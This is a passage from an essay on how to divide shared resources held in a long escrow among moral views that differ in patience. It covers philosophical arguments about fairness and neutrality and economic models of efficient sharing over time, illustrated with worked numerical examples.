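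By this test, those with impatient views have a complaint, since people seldom choose their moral convictions. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) describes a man who learned to love steak when it cost no more than a hamburger, and who couldn't have foreseen that it would one day cost five times as much. People who came to care most about those now alive, before anyone proposed an escrow, are in a similar position. Their complaint may even be stronger, because someone would deliberately choose the length of an escrow, whereas a market sets the price of steak.

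Cohen makes an exception for burdens that people wouldn't choose to be without. A believer whose religion makes him feel guilty can't claim compensation for the guilt, because he thinks he ought to feel it. A believer who can't afford to build a monument to his god may have a claim, unless his religion demands the monument because it is expensive. The exception doesn't apply to discounters, who would gladly do without the wait, though it would apply to people who valued waiting as a sacrifice.

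According to Knight, Cohen later went further and held that people deserve compensation even for expensive tastes they chose to develop, if those tastes rest on judgments about what is valuable. Moral views plainly rest on such judgments. Knight objects that almost every choice does too, even that of a man who lets dice decide what he drinks and so acquires a taste for Diet Coke. Cohen would then have to compensate nearly everyone, which brings back the problem of the champagne drinkers. Dworkin has also argued that compensating people for bad luck in their tastes ends up requiring that everyone be made equally well off, though *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* argues that he hasn't shown that it does.

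This debate is mostly about how much people should receive, but an escrow affects when they receive it. Dworkin's theory allows inequalities that arise because some people "choose to invest rather than consume" (*Liberalism, justice, and markets*, 2000), so impatient people who spent their share early would have no complaint about being poorer later. But an escrow prevents them from spending it early. Dworkin's objection to expensive tastes is a good reason not to give impatient people more resources than others, but a poor reason to stop them from using their own share sooner.

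Whether the delay is unfair also depends on whether the people who lose by it already own their shares. Dworkin allows that someone might deserve compensation if he never received his fair share to use as he wished. If each view's holders are entitled to 20 units today, the escrow keeps those units from their owners. But if distant galaxies belong to nobody until the escrow opens, it takes nothing from anyone, and equal shares in year 50 treat everyone alike. The second position is plausible for galaxies that nobody can reach yet, but much less plausible for wealth and medicine that people could use now.

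### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Holders of impatient views could also object that an escrow takes sides between moral views. Political philosophers distinguish two ways a policy can avoid taking sides. Lowry (2011) explains in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* that a policy has neutrality of justification if it can be justified without relying on any controversial claim about what gives life value. A policy has neutrality of effect if it doesn't make some ideas of the good life more successful than others.

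Lowry reports that most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality have the neutrality of reasons in mind. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable, since even a just society makes some ways of life harder to sustain. His principles of justice are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own idea of a good life. His argument for them therefore doesn't assume that any such idea is true, as the encyclopaedia entry *Neutrality* (2015) explains.

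According to Patten, almost no policy has neutral effects. Boring and unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain under basic liberties than they would be if the law trapped people in them, and liberals don't think this calls for compensation. If that's right, an escrow isn't unjust merely because it hurts impatient views more than patient ones.

Whether the justification for an escrow is neutral depends on the reasons given. One reason, that nobody knows which view is right, doesn't favour any view, but MacAskill's case for a 10,000-year reflection already assumes a time-neutral view. Supporters of an escrow could rely on the first reason alone, but it shows only that more knowledge would be useful. To decide whether to wait 5 years or 10,000, someone has to weigh the value of that knowledge against the loss from waiting, and the views in dispute disagree enormously about the size of that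 loss. So even the justification for a particular date can't be entirely neutral.

Patten thinks neutral reasons aren't enough to make a policy neutral. A government might make the majority religion official only to strengthen its own authority, without judging that religion to be true, and most people would still say it had taken sides. He proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ideas of the good life equally, whatever the results. If a town lets any team use a field, it treats softball and cricket players alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

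An escrow with the same release date for everyone seems to pass this test too. But if its managers also invest the pool, the growth doesn't benefit anyone who dies before the release. Patten says a town that builds a skateboard park should try to provide comparable facilities for people who prefer swimming or squash. If the managers serve patient views by growing the pool, an early release could be the comparable service for impatient ones.

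### Is impatience just a mistake?

Supporters of an escrow might answer that impatient views lose because they are wrong. Most philosophers think pure time preference is wrong, and Dworkin argues that a good society doesn't compensate people for preferences that its basic institutions declare wrong.

Supporters of delay can't easily use this reply, because their reason for deferring the allocation is that nobody has settled which views are wrong. Whether all dates deserve equal weight is also disputed, and treating it as settled would exempt it from the uncertainty that is supposed to justify the wait.

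They could respond that uncertainty comes in degrees. Someone can be nearly certain that pure time preference is a mistake and still have no idea whether to accept the total view. That is reasonable, but it supports giving the discounting view a smaller share, perhaps 5 units instead of 20. It doesn't justify ignoring the effect of delay on that share. After 50 years, the 5 units would be worth less than 2 by the view's own standards, so the same doubts would count against the view twice.

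The reply also works only against views that discount, which the existing-people and present-suffering views don't.

### The complaint against immediate division

Dividing everything today would harm other claimants. Suppose 1% of people hold some view now, but 30% would hold it after 50 years of reflection. If resources are divided in proportion to each view's supporters, immediate division gives this view 1% of them instead of 30%. That is a loss of 97%, compared with the 63% the discounting view loses by waiting. A view that nobody has thought of yet would receive nothing.

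Even careful people expect to change their minds. Open Philanthropy builds expertise in several fields partly because it may find a different worldview most convincing in ten years. Barrett and Schmidt point out that future people, unlike most other groups, can't defend their interests in politics or markets. On one of the more conservative estimates they cite, there will be 10,000 future people for each person alive today, and none of them could take part in an immediate division of resources.

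If shares follow credence, the complaint that immediate division is unfair to views that might gain from reflection is weaker than it looks. Anyone who expects further reflection to raise their credence in a view should raise it already. Suppose a view has a credence of 10%, with a one-in-four chance of rising to 40% and a three-in-four chance of falling to zero. Of 100 units, immediate division gives it 10, and waiting gives it 10 on average. Its supporters and opponents both expect to win the argument. Waiting may well direct more resources to whichever view is right, which is a good reason to wait, but no view's supporters can claim that benefit in advance. By contrast, everyone can predict who will lose from delay.

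This answer doesn't help people who aren't born yet. Dividing everything now would certainly exclude them, which is the most serious objection to doing it. How much present people owe them is less clear. Barrett and Schmidt note that many theories of justice between generations require only that later people reach some minimum standard. A division could meet that standard by reserving plenty of resources for them, without giving them an equal say over every galaxy. The two complaints are easier to reconcile than they seem, because people with impatient views mostly need a small amount soon, while future people need a large amount later.

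### What impatient views can claim

No release date affects all views equally. A later date hurts impatient views more than others, while an earlier one gives unpopular views less time to win supporters and excludes more people who aren't yet born. Releasing some resources now and the rest later would spread these losses differently, but wouldn't remove them.

Since every schedule hurts someone, people with impatient views can't demand one that doesn't hurt them. They also can't demand full compensation, because that would require making all views equally successful, however hard some are to satisfy. They can reasonably ask the managers to keep their losses as small as the purpose of the escrow allows. Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can override. He says that policies that prevent people from fulfilling their religious commitments should be the "least burdensome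 means" to some compelling goal, and moral convictions can matter to people as much as religious commitments do.

An escrow would often fail this test. People can study ethics for 50 years without locking up medicine, so locking it up would do huge harm and add almost nothing to their knowledge. A lock on distant galaxies is much easier to defend, because most people alive today would lose very little and it would prevent a division that nobody could easily reverse. People choosing a schedule behind a veil of ignorance would probably want an exception for urgent needs. Without one, they could turn out to hold a view that loses nearly everything, whereas with one, the other views might lose only 1% of their shares.

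How strong a claim is also depends on what its holders would lose. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whom Cohen quotes, says that a man may care more about building a monument to his god than about having enough to eat, but his claim on others for food is still stronger. By this standard, people in severe pain, and people who will die without treatment before the release, have the strongest claims. Those claims don't depend on whether the present-suffering or existing-people view is correct, and they may justify help beyond those views' shares. Discounters, and people who just want happy lives to begin soon, have only the weaker claim to have their losses minimised, unless they can show that they are already entitled to their shares. They may still get an earlier share by agreement, whether or not the original delay was unfair, because trading dates can benefit patient views too.

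## How an efficient division gives impatient views more at first

Suppose an escrow releases a tranche every year and always divides it equally between an impatient view, which discounts at 3% a year, and a patient view, which discounts at 1%. Both would gain, by their own standards, if the impatient view received a little more now and gave up three times that amount in year 50. The impatient view would give up as much as 4.5 times the amount, and the patient view would accept anything above 1.65 times. A division is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would benefit one view without harming another, so equal tranches are not Pareto-efficient when views differ in patience.

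### A cake at every date

Gollier and Zeckhauser's *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2005) gives the standard analysis of efficient sharing over time. It models a group that receives a cake at every date. The cake doesn't keep, so the members must divide and eat it at once. They know the size of every future cake and can commit at the start to a plan for all dates. In an escrow, the cakes are tranches and the members are views, and each view uses its slices for its own aims.

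Every efficient plan solves a weighted-sum problem. If each view has a constant discount rate, the problem is to

maximise the sum over all views of λ × ∫ e^(−δt) u(c(t)) dt,

where the slices c(t) must add up to the whole cake at every date. Each view has its own discount rate δ, its own slices c(t) and its own function u, which gives the good it can do with a slice. It also has a weight λ, which reflects its bargaining power or someone's judgment of what it deserves. Efficiency doesn't determine the weights. A plan that gives one view nearly everything can be efficient too, so the model can improve the timing of a division without showing that the division is fair.

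What a view receives in one year doesn't change the value of what it receives in another, so the problem splits into a separate one for each date. The solution has to meet a first-order condition, which is that at any date

λ × e^(−δt) × u′(c) = p(t)

for every view. Here u′(c) is the good that a little more cake would do, and p(t) is a number that all the views share, which works as the price of cake at that date. If the left side were larger for one view than for another, moving a crumb to that view would raise the weighted sum. As time passes, e^(−δt) shrinks faster for an impatient view than for a patient one. To keep the two sides equal, the impatient view's u′(c) has to rise compared with the patient view's, and because returns diminish, this means a smaller slice.

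When the cake stays the same size, each slice changes at the rate

dc/dt = T × (δ̄ − δ).

T is the view's tolerance for fluctuations, −u′(c)/u″(c), which is large when the view places little value on a steady supply. δ̄ is the average of the views' discount rates, weighted by their tolerances. A view's slice therefore grows while its discount rate is below this average and shrinks while its rate is above it. A view with very low tolerance keeps nearly the same slice throughout, however patient or impatient it is. If the cake grows or shrinks, more of the change goes to the more tolerant views.

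Economists usually assume that views become more tolerant as their slices grow. If so, the average falls over time, because patient views gain influence on it as they gain cake. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, the members' discount rates have a mean of 5%, with many low rates and a long tail of high ones. The group first discounts at 7.5%, because the impatient have most of the cake, and reaches 5% after 20 years. Members with rates above 7.5% get less every year. Those with lower rates get more for a while and then less, so moderately patient members receive their largest slices partway through.

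### Two views with equal budgets

We can apply these formulas to the discounting and time-neutral views from the running example. The escrow releases one unit a year, and each year there is a 1% risk that a collapse ends the releases for good. This risk raises the discounting view's rate from 2% to 3% and the time-neutral view's from 0% to 1%. Without it, a time-neutral view would add up value over an endless future, and the totals would often be infinite and useless for comparing plans.

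Suppose also that value is logarithmic, so that each doubling of a slice adds the same amount of good. Then η, which measures how quickly extra resources lose value, equals 1. T equals c, and the first-order condition makes each view's slice proportional to λe^(−δt).

That leaves the weights. One natural choice is to give the views equal budgets, meaning that their slices have the same total cost at the prices p(t). At any date a view's slice costs p(t) × c, which is λe^(−δt), and over all dates this adds up to λ/δ. Equal budgets therefore require weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and the discounting view's share in year t is

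3 / (3 + e^(0.02t)).

| Year | Discounting view | Time-neutral view | Average discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 65% | 35% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 52% | 48% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 29% | 71% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 5% | 95% | 1.1% |

The discounting view receives the larger share for about the first 55 years and the smaller share after that. Its weight of 3 to 1 is not favouritism, because it gets more early resources by giving up a larger amount of later ones. On average it receives only about 40% of everything the escrow releases before the collapse. Even if the collapse never came, it would receive only 69 years' worth of releases in total.

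Both views do better than they would with half of every tranche. The discounting view does as well as it would with 57.6% of every tranche, a gain of 15%, and the time-neutral view does as well as it would with 55.1%, a gain of 10%. No fixed split could give both views this much, since the two shares add up to almost 113%. Neither view can lose, because with equal budgets each could choose half of every tranche, and each prefers something else.

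Equal tranches are therefore wasteful as well as bad for impatient views, even though they look even-handed. In this example they reduce the patient view's share by a tenth, so a patient view would be mistaken to support them in the belief that it gains whatever its impatient rival loses.

How much the views gain depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. The table shows the same example for two other values of η, again with equal budgets.

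| η | Discounting view's share in year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Its gain | Time-neutral view's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 26% |
| 1 | 75% | 52% | 29% | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 63% | 51% | 39% | 7% | 7% |

When η is 0, twice the resources do twice the good, as the retained-value formula also assumes. The efficient plan then gives the discounting view everything for 46 years and the time-neutral view everything afterwards. At higher values of η, a steadier supply is worth more under both views, and there is less to gain from trading earlier resources for later ones. The case for giving impatient views more at first is therefore strongest for views like the total view, whose η is close to 0.

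Gollier and Zeckhauser's model also works for views that don't discount the future but still lose by waiting. For the existing-people view, Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 a year has the same effect as a discount rate of 2.5%, or 3.5% if the risk of collapse is included. An early-lives view with a 100-year deadline would receive more before year 100 and nothing afterward. The present-suffering view fits the model less well because it may need only one unit, which an efficient plan would release immediately.

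### Sharing a stock

Most of the resources in space can be saved for later, unlike these cakes. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) models a group sharing a stock that it can store, use up or allow to grow. The rule for slices is almost the same, but the return on leaving one more unit in the stock replaces the average discount rate. A view's spending therefore rises while that return exceeds the view's discount rate and falls while the return is below that rate.

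For example, suppose a pool of 100 units keeps its size until someone spends it, and each view owns 50. With logarithmic value and the same discount rates as before, the discounting view would spend 3% of its remaining units each year and the time-neutral view 1%. At first they would spend 1.5 and 0.5 units a year, the same 75% and 25% split. After 50 years the discounting view would have spent 39 units and the time-neutral view 20.

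Nobody has to work out an ideal schedule in this case, because the holders of each view produce it by spending their own half when they like. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) illustrates this with twins who inherit a fortune, Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. A planner who thinks the twins deserve equal shares can give each of them half and let her decide when to spend it. An escrow with one release date for everyone rules this solution out.

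### The patient end up with nearly everything

In the worked example, the discounting view's share is 5% after 200 years and less than 1% after 300. Ramsey expected something similar in 1928, writing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker 1980) confirmed this for an economy that has settled into a constant state. In Becker's model, the most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages (Mitra and Sorger 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*).

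Later researchers asked whether an economy would reach that state. It may not if time is modeled in separate steps, such as years. Wealth can then cycle or move chaotically, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that when time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original model, the most patient household always owns everything after some finite time. Heal and Millner found the same tendency for a shared stock, where all consumption eventually goes to the most patient member.

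Wages protect the impatient households in Becker's model only because nobody can borrow, so nobody can sell their future wages. In Truman Bewley's 1982 model, which allows borrowing, the consumption of everyone except the most patient falls to zero. In an escrow, the equivalent of a wage would be a minimum share of each tranche that no view could give up in advance. This minimum would prevent some efficient trades but keep any view from disappearing.

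The discounting view loses very little, by its present standards, when its share is concentrated in the early years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, only 5% of the total weight it gives to all dates falls after year 100. People who hold the same view in year 100 may disagree, because they will care about their own present as much as people today care about theirs, and their predecessors will have traded away most of their share.

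### Plans that people later want to change

These successors would have reason to ask for a new division. Suppose that whenever the shares in the worked example became equal, people divided the remaining releases afresh and again gave both views equal budgets. Every 55 years the discounting view's share would jump from 50% back to 75%. The time-neutral view would repeatedly get a small share and never receive the large one that was meant to follow. Its outcome would be only as good as a permanent share of 35%, compared with 66% for the discounting view. Supporters of the time-neutral view who foresaw this would refuse the efficient plan and insist on equal tranches.

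The twins face the same problem if their planner comes back after ten years. Ada has spent most of her money and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who considers only the future thinks the sisters deserve equal shares of what remains, so she takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha.

Some decisions can't be split into private shares. A shared escrow's opening date and the total size of each release, for example, are the same for every view. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups that must choose a common stream of consumption, and find that a group's choices can be inconsistent over time even if every member is consistent. In their example, Constantine gives each day 0.5 times the weight of the day before, and Patience gives it 0.8 times. They choose the option with the larger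 total value for the two of them. Ten units of wellbeing each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 each tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options move one day later, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15, but when the next day comes they will switch to the ten.

This happens whenever a group adds up the values of members with different discount rates, because the total, like Weitzman's average, has a declining rate. Jackson and Yariv also prove, more generally, that a group's ranking of streams must be dictatorial if it respects unanimity and is time-consistent. A ranking respects unanimity if it never rejects a stream that every member prefers, and they call it time-consistent if moving two streams later never reverses their order. A dictatorial ranking uses one member's discount rate and ignores everyone with a different one.

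A time-consistent ranking has to use a single constant discount rate, and the proof shows that if no member holds that rate, the group can reject a change that every member wants. For example, a group might have one member who cares only about the first of three periods and another who weights all three equally, and compromise by giving each period half the weight of the one before. A change adds 1 unit in the first period, removes 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Both members gain 1 unit by their own weights, but the group's formula gives 1 − 3 + 1.5, a loss of half a unit, so the group rejects the change.

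Voting doesn't solve the problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third member gives each period half the weight of the one before, and a second possible change adds 2 units, removes 6 and adds 3 in successive periods. Two of the three members prefer the first change to no change, a different pair prefers the second change to the first, and the remaining pair prefers no change to the second. If a committee votes on release schedules, the person who sets the order of votes could therefore get whatever result they want.

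Millner and Heal reply that the theorem tacitly assumes the group must rank future streams the same way at every date. Without that assumption, a group can stick to its plans and still give every view weight, provided that each view's weight shrinks over time at that view's own discount rate. In the worked example, weights of 3 to 1 at the start would become equal by year 55, and the original plan would still be best. This amounts to judging each view by everything it has received since the start. Permanent property rights have the same effect, because Ada's past spending reduces what she has left. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that such shifting weights can arise from efficient sharing in an economy where people save and produce.

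The reply works well for a fixed group like the twins. It is less convincing for an escrow that lasts for generations, and Millner and Heal themselves think that successive decision-makers will probably start afresh each time. In their example, a nation finds a huge oil deposit, and the citizens of each period decide how much to extract according to their own opinions about the future. The trustees of a long escrow would be in a similar position.

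A rule that any change needs everyone's agreement would protect the patient view's later share, but only if the institution that enforces it lasts as long as the plan. Heal and Millner point out that once a group has adopted an efficient plan, no later revision can make some members better off without harming others. If one could, the group could have included it in the plan from the start. Someone will therefore always have a reason to veto a change.

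### What people do when they decide for a group

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports experiments in which participants acted as planners for other people. To control everyone's patience, the experimenters used coloured tokens in place of real delays. A blue token stood for the earliest period and was worth one cent to any recipient. To a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9, a red token was worth 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. For a group of recipients with different discount factors, a planner might choose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones, and then between 105 red tokens and 160 grey ones.

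Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, meaning that they were more impatient when the earlier option was immediate. Fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the theorem's definition. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, and the others also seemed to dislike inequality between recipients. Millner and Heal object that each planner made only one-off choices and so never had the chance to abandon an earlier plan. The experiment shows that people trying to serve a mixed group don't apply a constant discount rate, but not that they would go back on their plans. Millner and Heal also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, in which shifting weights fit the data much better than a single shared discount rate.

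A field experiment in Pakistan did give people the chance to change their plans. In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers to divide household visits between two days, one week apart. The workers decided alone and in randomly formed pairs. They chose a week before the earlier day and again on that day, at 15 exchange rates between earlier and later visits. The researchers would implement one of the decisions, so the workers had a reason to answer truthfully.

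When the earlier day arrived, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to it than they had a week before, and pairs assigned 13% fewer. The more present-biased member of each pair had most of the influence on the pair's choice. This suggests a board of trustees might be more tempted to open an escrow early than its members would be on their own. The evidence is only suggestive, because the workers were putting off effort for a week, whereas trustees would be holding back resources for decades. People also changed their plans when deciding alone, so disagreement within the pairs accounts for only part of the effect.

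### When views want to fund the same thing

The discussion so far has assumed that what one view's share is spent on has no value on another view. But creating happy lives is good on both a discounting total view and a time-neutral one, whichever view's share pays for it. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models funders in this position, who differ in how patient they are but all care about the total spent on a shared cause at each date, whoever pays for it. In the simplest versions of the model, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later.

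For example, suppose again that there are 100 units, that unspent units neither grow nor shrink, and that each funder has 50, but that the value in each year depends on the logarithm of their combined spending. If each funder takes the other's schedule as given, the one who discounts at 3% pays for everything at first. Its spending falls from 2 units a year to 0.5, and its money runs out after 46 years. The funder who discounts at 1% starts spending only then, also at 0.5 units a year, and its spending then declines by 1% a year.

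Neither funder would gain by changing its schedule alone. While the impatient funder is active, total spending falls by 3% a year, so by the patient funder's standards an extra unit does more good the later it is spent. Once the patient funder takes over, spending falls by only 1% a year, which is too slow for the impatient funder to gain by saving anything for that period. The two therefore spend at different times without an agreement, whereas in Gollier and Zeckhauser's model such a division between views requires either a common plan or a market.

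Trammell finds that when funders share a cause, the less patient ones have a first-mover advantage. An impatient funder can spend its money quickly, knowing that a patient one will support the cause later. The patient funder would like the early money to last longer, but spending early itself would only leave less for later. It therefore gets early benefits that it didn't pay for, but has to fund the cause alone for the whole distant future.

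Acting patiently matters most to patient funders with little money. Trammell compares what such a funder achieves by following its own discount rate with what it would achieve if it had to spend at a less patient rate. The ratio of the first to the second typically grows without limit as the funder's share of the total budget approaches zero. A small contribution adds almost nothing while richer, impatient funders are still spending, but can do a great deal of good after they stop. Trammell applies these results to laws that would make charitable funds pay out a minimum amount each year. An escrow that required each view to spend its tranche soon after receiving it would similarly harm patient views by forcing them to spend in the years that impatient views already cover.

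## Early partial releases

A front-loaded schedule is efficient, but it requires agreed weights, a plan for every date and trustees who will follow the plan for generations. It would be simpler to release a small part of the escrow at the start and lock up the rest for the full 50 years. Someone would then have to decide who receives the early units and whether those units count against later shares.

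### Three rules for the same five units

Suppose, as before, that 1 unit would relieve all present suffering. Suppose also that 4 units would give everyone now alive good medicine and a comfortable income for life. (The 4 is as arbitrary as the 1, and real costs could be far lower.) The urgent claims of the present-suffering and existing-people views then add up to 5 of the 100 units, which the escrow could release under any of three rules:

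- Equal tranches: each of the five views receives 1 unit now and 19 in year 50.
- Gift: the present-suffering view receives 1 unit now and the existing-people view 4. In year 50 all five views share the other 95 units equally, at 19 each.
- Advance: the same two views receive the same early units, but the managers deduct them from the final shares. In year 50 the present-suffering view receives 19 units, the existing-people view 16 and the others 20 each.

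The table compares these rules with a full lock, assuming the pool stays the same size. For the first three views, whose holders can always use more resources, it shows what their whole share is worth in today's units. For the last two, it shows the fraction of their goal that the holders achieve.

| View | Full lock | Equal tranches | Gift | Advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-neutral | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
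| Discounting | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Early-lives (100-year deadline) | 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Existing-people | 38% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Present-suffering | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With equal tranches nobody does worse than under a full lock, and the discounting and early-lives views gain a little. But the existing-people view receives only a quarter of what it needs, while holders of the time-neutral view receive a unit that they would have been happy to leave in the escrow. (The 53% assumes that the early unit reaches a random quarter of the population. If it went to the oldest quarter, the figure would be 63%, because more of the others would live to see year 50.)

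Under the gift rule, the three views without urgent claims each lose 5% of their final share to fund the release. They lose nothing under the advance rule, provided that the deduction grows with the pool, as interest would. The choice of rule hardly matters to holders of the present-suffering view, who have little use for their last 19 units.

All three rules leave 95 units for later, but they require different decisions at the start. Equal tranches require a list of recognised views before any reflection, and supporters of one view could split it into two to receive two tranches. The other rules need only a decision about which claims are urgent.

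The managers may also be unable to recover an advance that turns out to be too large. If 50 years of reflection persuaded people that the existing-people view deserved only 2 units, its holders would already have spent 4, and the extra 2 would be a gift after all. The other views would still lose no more than the 5 units released early.

### Limited and unlimited claims

Small releases can achieve a lot for some views because those views need only limited resources. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that if AI made the world enormously rich, a small fraction of global output could nearly satisfy many values that have diminishing returns. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. For an extremely rich state, giving 10% of its output to foreign aid rather than 0.1%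 might not matter much, but giving 0.1% rather than nothing could be crucial. Similarly, a planner who cared only slightly about farmed animals would discourage factory farming once society was rich enough to do so with little sacrifice.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the same reasoning to space. People with fairly ordinary ideas of a good future might want only the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted, although the first group would have only one of the reachable galaxies, which Ord estimates number about 20 billion.

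The discounting view in the running example has no such limit, because each of its 20 units would add 0.63 units of value if moved from year 50 to today. Advancing 4.1 units would raise its retained value from 37% to 50%, but only advancing all 20 would raise it to 100%. To make up its whole loss with a gift, the managers would have to release 13.6 units, which would reduce every view's final share from 20 units to 17.3. Supporters of the early-lives view could then ask for similar treatment.

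This view takes so many resources to satisfy because its demands have no limit, more than because of the discounting. Someone who discounted at 2% but only wanted to vaccinate everyone now alive would be content with a small release.

An early release can also reduce how much a view loses from further delay. If the existing-people view's 4 units went to medicine that kept nearly everyone now alive from dying before year 50, those people could lose much less by waiting for their other claims to be met. Bostrom and colleagues make the related point that people who expect extremely long lives may discount remote benefits less heavily.

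But the limits on what people want can also disappear as they get richer. Forethought considers people who need a modest amount of some goods and would also like as much as possible of something else. A bargain struck today might give them most of what they want by supplying the modest amount. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and no small share can satisfy their remaining wish for more. This is a reason to settle limited claims early.

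### Exaggerated urgency

The gift rule rewards people for claiming urgent needs. If holders of the time-neutral view falsely claimed an urgent need for 4 units and the managers believed them, they would end up with 22.2 units instead of 19, and each of the other views would lose 0.8. Under the advance rule, the same lie would gain them nothing, since they would receive 4 units early and 16 later. Deducting early units from later shares therefore deters holders of patient views from lying. It does not restrain holders of the discounting view, who could honestly ask for all 20 units in advance.

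Managers can check some claims directly, for instance by surveying how many people are poor or ill. But they have no comparable way to measure how heavily a view discounts the future.

*Who Cares More?* (Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv, 2021) studies how a planner could get impatient people to reveal their impatience without charging anyone. In the model, the planner hands out identical goods, such as public housing units, that become available at different dates. Each person needs one unit and wants it sooner, but some people are more impatient than others.

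The method works because impatient people are more willing to gamble on when they receive a good. Suppose one option delivers the good in year 25, and another uses a coin toss to decide whether to deliver it immediately or in year 100. Someone who discounts at 3% a year values the first option at 0.48 of an immediate delivery and the second at 0.53, so they choose the coin toss. Someone who discounts at 1% values them at 0.78 and 0.68, so they choose year 25. For the impatient person, the good has already lost more than half of its value by year 25, so they would lose less by waiting until year 100 than they would gain by getting it immediately.

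If the planner could see how impatient everyone was, the best plan might serve all the impatient people first when there are few of them. When there are many, some have to wait anyway, and after a long enough wait, further delay harms them less than it harms patient people. The best plan may then give impatient people the earliest and latest dates and patient people the dates in between. With discount rates of 3% and 1% and equal weight for everyone, the case for serving a patient person instead of an impatient one is strongest in year 55.

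The main result is that when the planner can't observe impatience, the best menu always leads patient people to choose a single block of middle dates and impatient people to choose a lottery over very early and very late ones. Giving everyone the same mixture of dates is never best, however many degrees of impatience there are. In some cases the planner does as well as if it could observe everyone's impatience.

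In other cases patient people would be tempted to take the lottery, so the planner may have to make it worse by leaving some impatient people with nothing, even though goods remain. This deters patient people but hurts impatient people little, because a very late good is worth little to them. Patient people then do worse than if everyone had received the same mixture.

These results assume that each person wants exactly one unit, everyone prefers earlier dates, the supply is fixed, and nobody can pay to be served sooner. The planner also has to know roughly how many people are impatient. A treatment or a guaranteed income would fit these assumptions well, but a claim to as many units as possible would not.

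There is also evidence against the assumption about gambling. Standard discounting implies that people prefer a payment on a random date to the same payment on a fixed date equal to the average. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) found that almost all subjects violated this prediction in an experiment with real incentives. An escrow could avoid this problem by splitting a share between two dates instead of picking one at random. If value is proportional to resources, half a share now and half in year 100 is worth as much as an even chance of getting the whole share at either date.

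The managers could, for example, let the holders of each view choose between 20 units in year 50 and a split of 1 unit now and 19 in year 100. Holders of the present-suffering view would choose the split, since 1 unit now is all they need. Under the discounting view, the split would be worth 3.6 of today's units and the 20 units in year 50 would be worth 7.4. Under the early-lives view, the split would be worth 1 and the 20 units would be worth 10. Holders of these two views would therefore wait until year 50, as would holders of the time-neutral view if they saw any risk of the escrow failing between year 50 and year 100.

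A second option of 4 units now and 16 in year 100 would likewise attract holders of the existing-people view. But if the early part were larger than about 5.4 units, holders of the discounting view would choose this option too. A menu like this can therefore identify small, urgent claims without requiring proof of urgency, but it can't be used to hand out large early shares.

### Taking turns

Managers can't split everything into tranches. For example, only one view's representative at a time can chair the escrow's board or control a particular launch site. Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Patience Ensures Fairness*, ask when claimants can share such things fairly just by taking turns, without money or lotteries. In their model, n claimants divide an endless series of time slots, and each slot goes entirely to one claimant. The division is proportional if every claimant values its own slots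 at no less than 1/n of the total.

They prove that a proportional division exists if, at every date, each claimant values all later slots together at least 2n − 3 times as much as the current one. To construct it, the claimants go through the slots in order and add them to a basket. When the next slot would make the basket worth more than 1/n to exactly one claimant, that claimant takes the basket, including the slot, and leaves. If the basket would be worth that much to several claimants, they skip the slot. At each stage they also hold some slots back so that those who remain have enough to divide.

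With five views, the later slots together must be worth at least 7 times the current one. A view that discounts at 2% a year meets this condition if each slot lasts no more than about 6.7 years. The guarantee weakens for impatient views because too much of the total value lies in the first few slots. If all five views discounted at 2% and each slot lasted 50 years, the first slot would be worth 63% of the total, the second 23% and all the others together 14%. Only two of the five views could then receive a fifth of the value. At this rate, the first slot is worth more than a fifth to every view once slots last longer than about 11.3 years. It is an open question whether a proportional division always exists for slots of between 6.7 and 11.3 years when views differ in patience.

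A stricter standard of fairness is that no claimant should prefer another's slots to its own. Brandl and Mackenzie prove that claimants can meet this standard too if they are patient enough and none ever prefers a later slot to an earlier one. But the patience their proof requires depends on a tower of six exponents, so for five claimants the slots would have to be extremely short. Much less patience may be enough.

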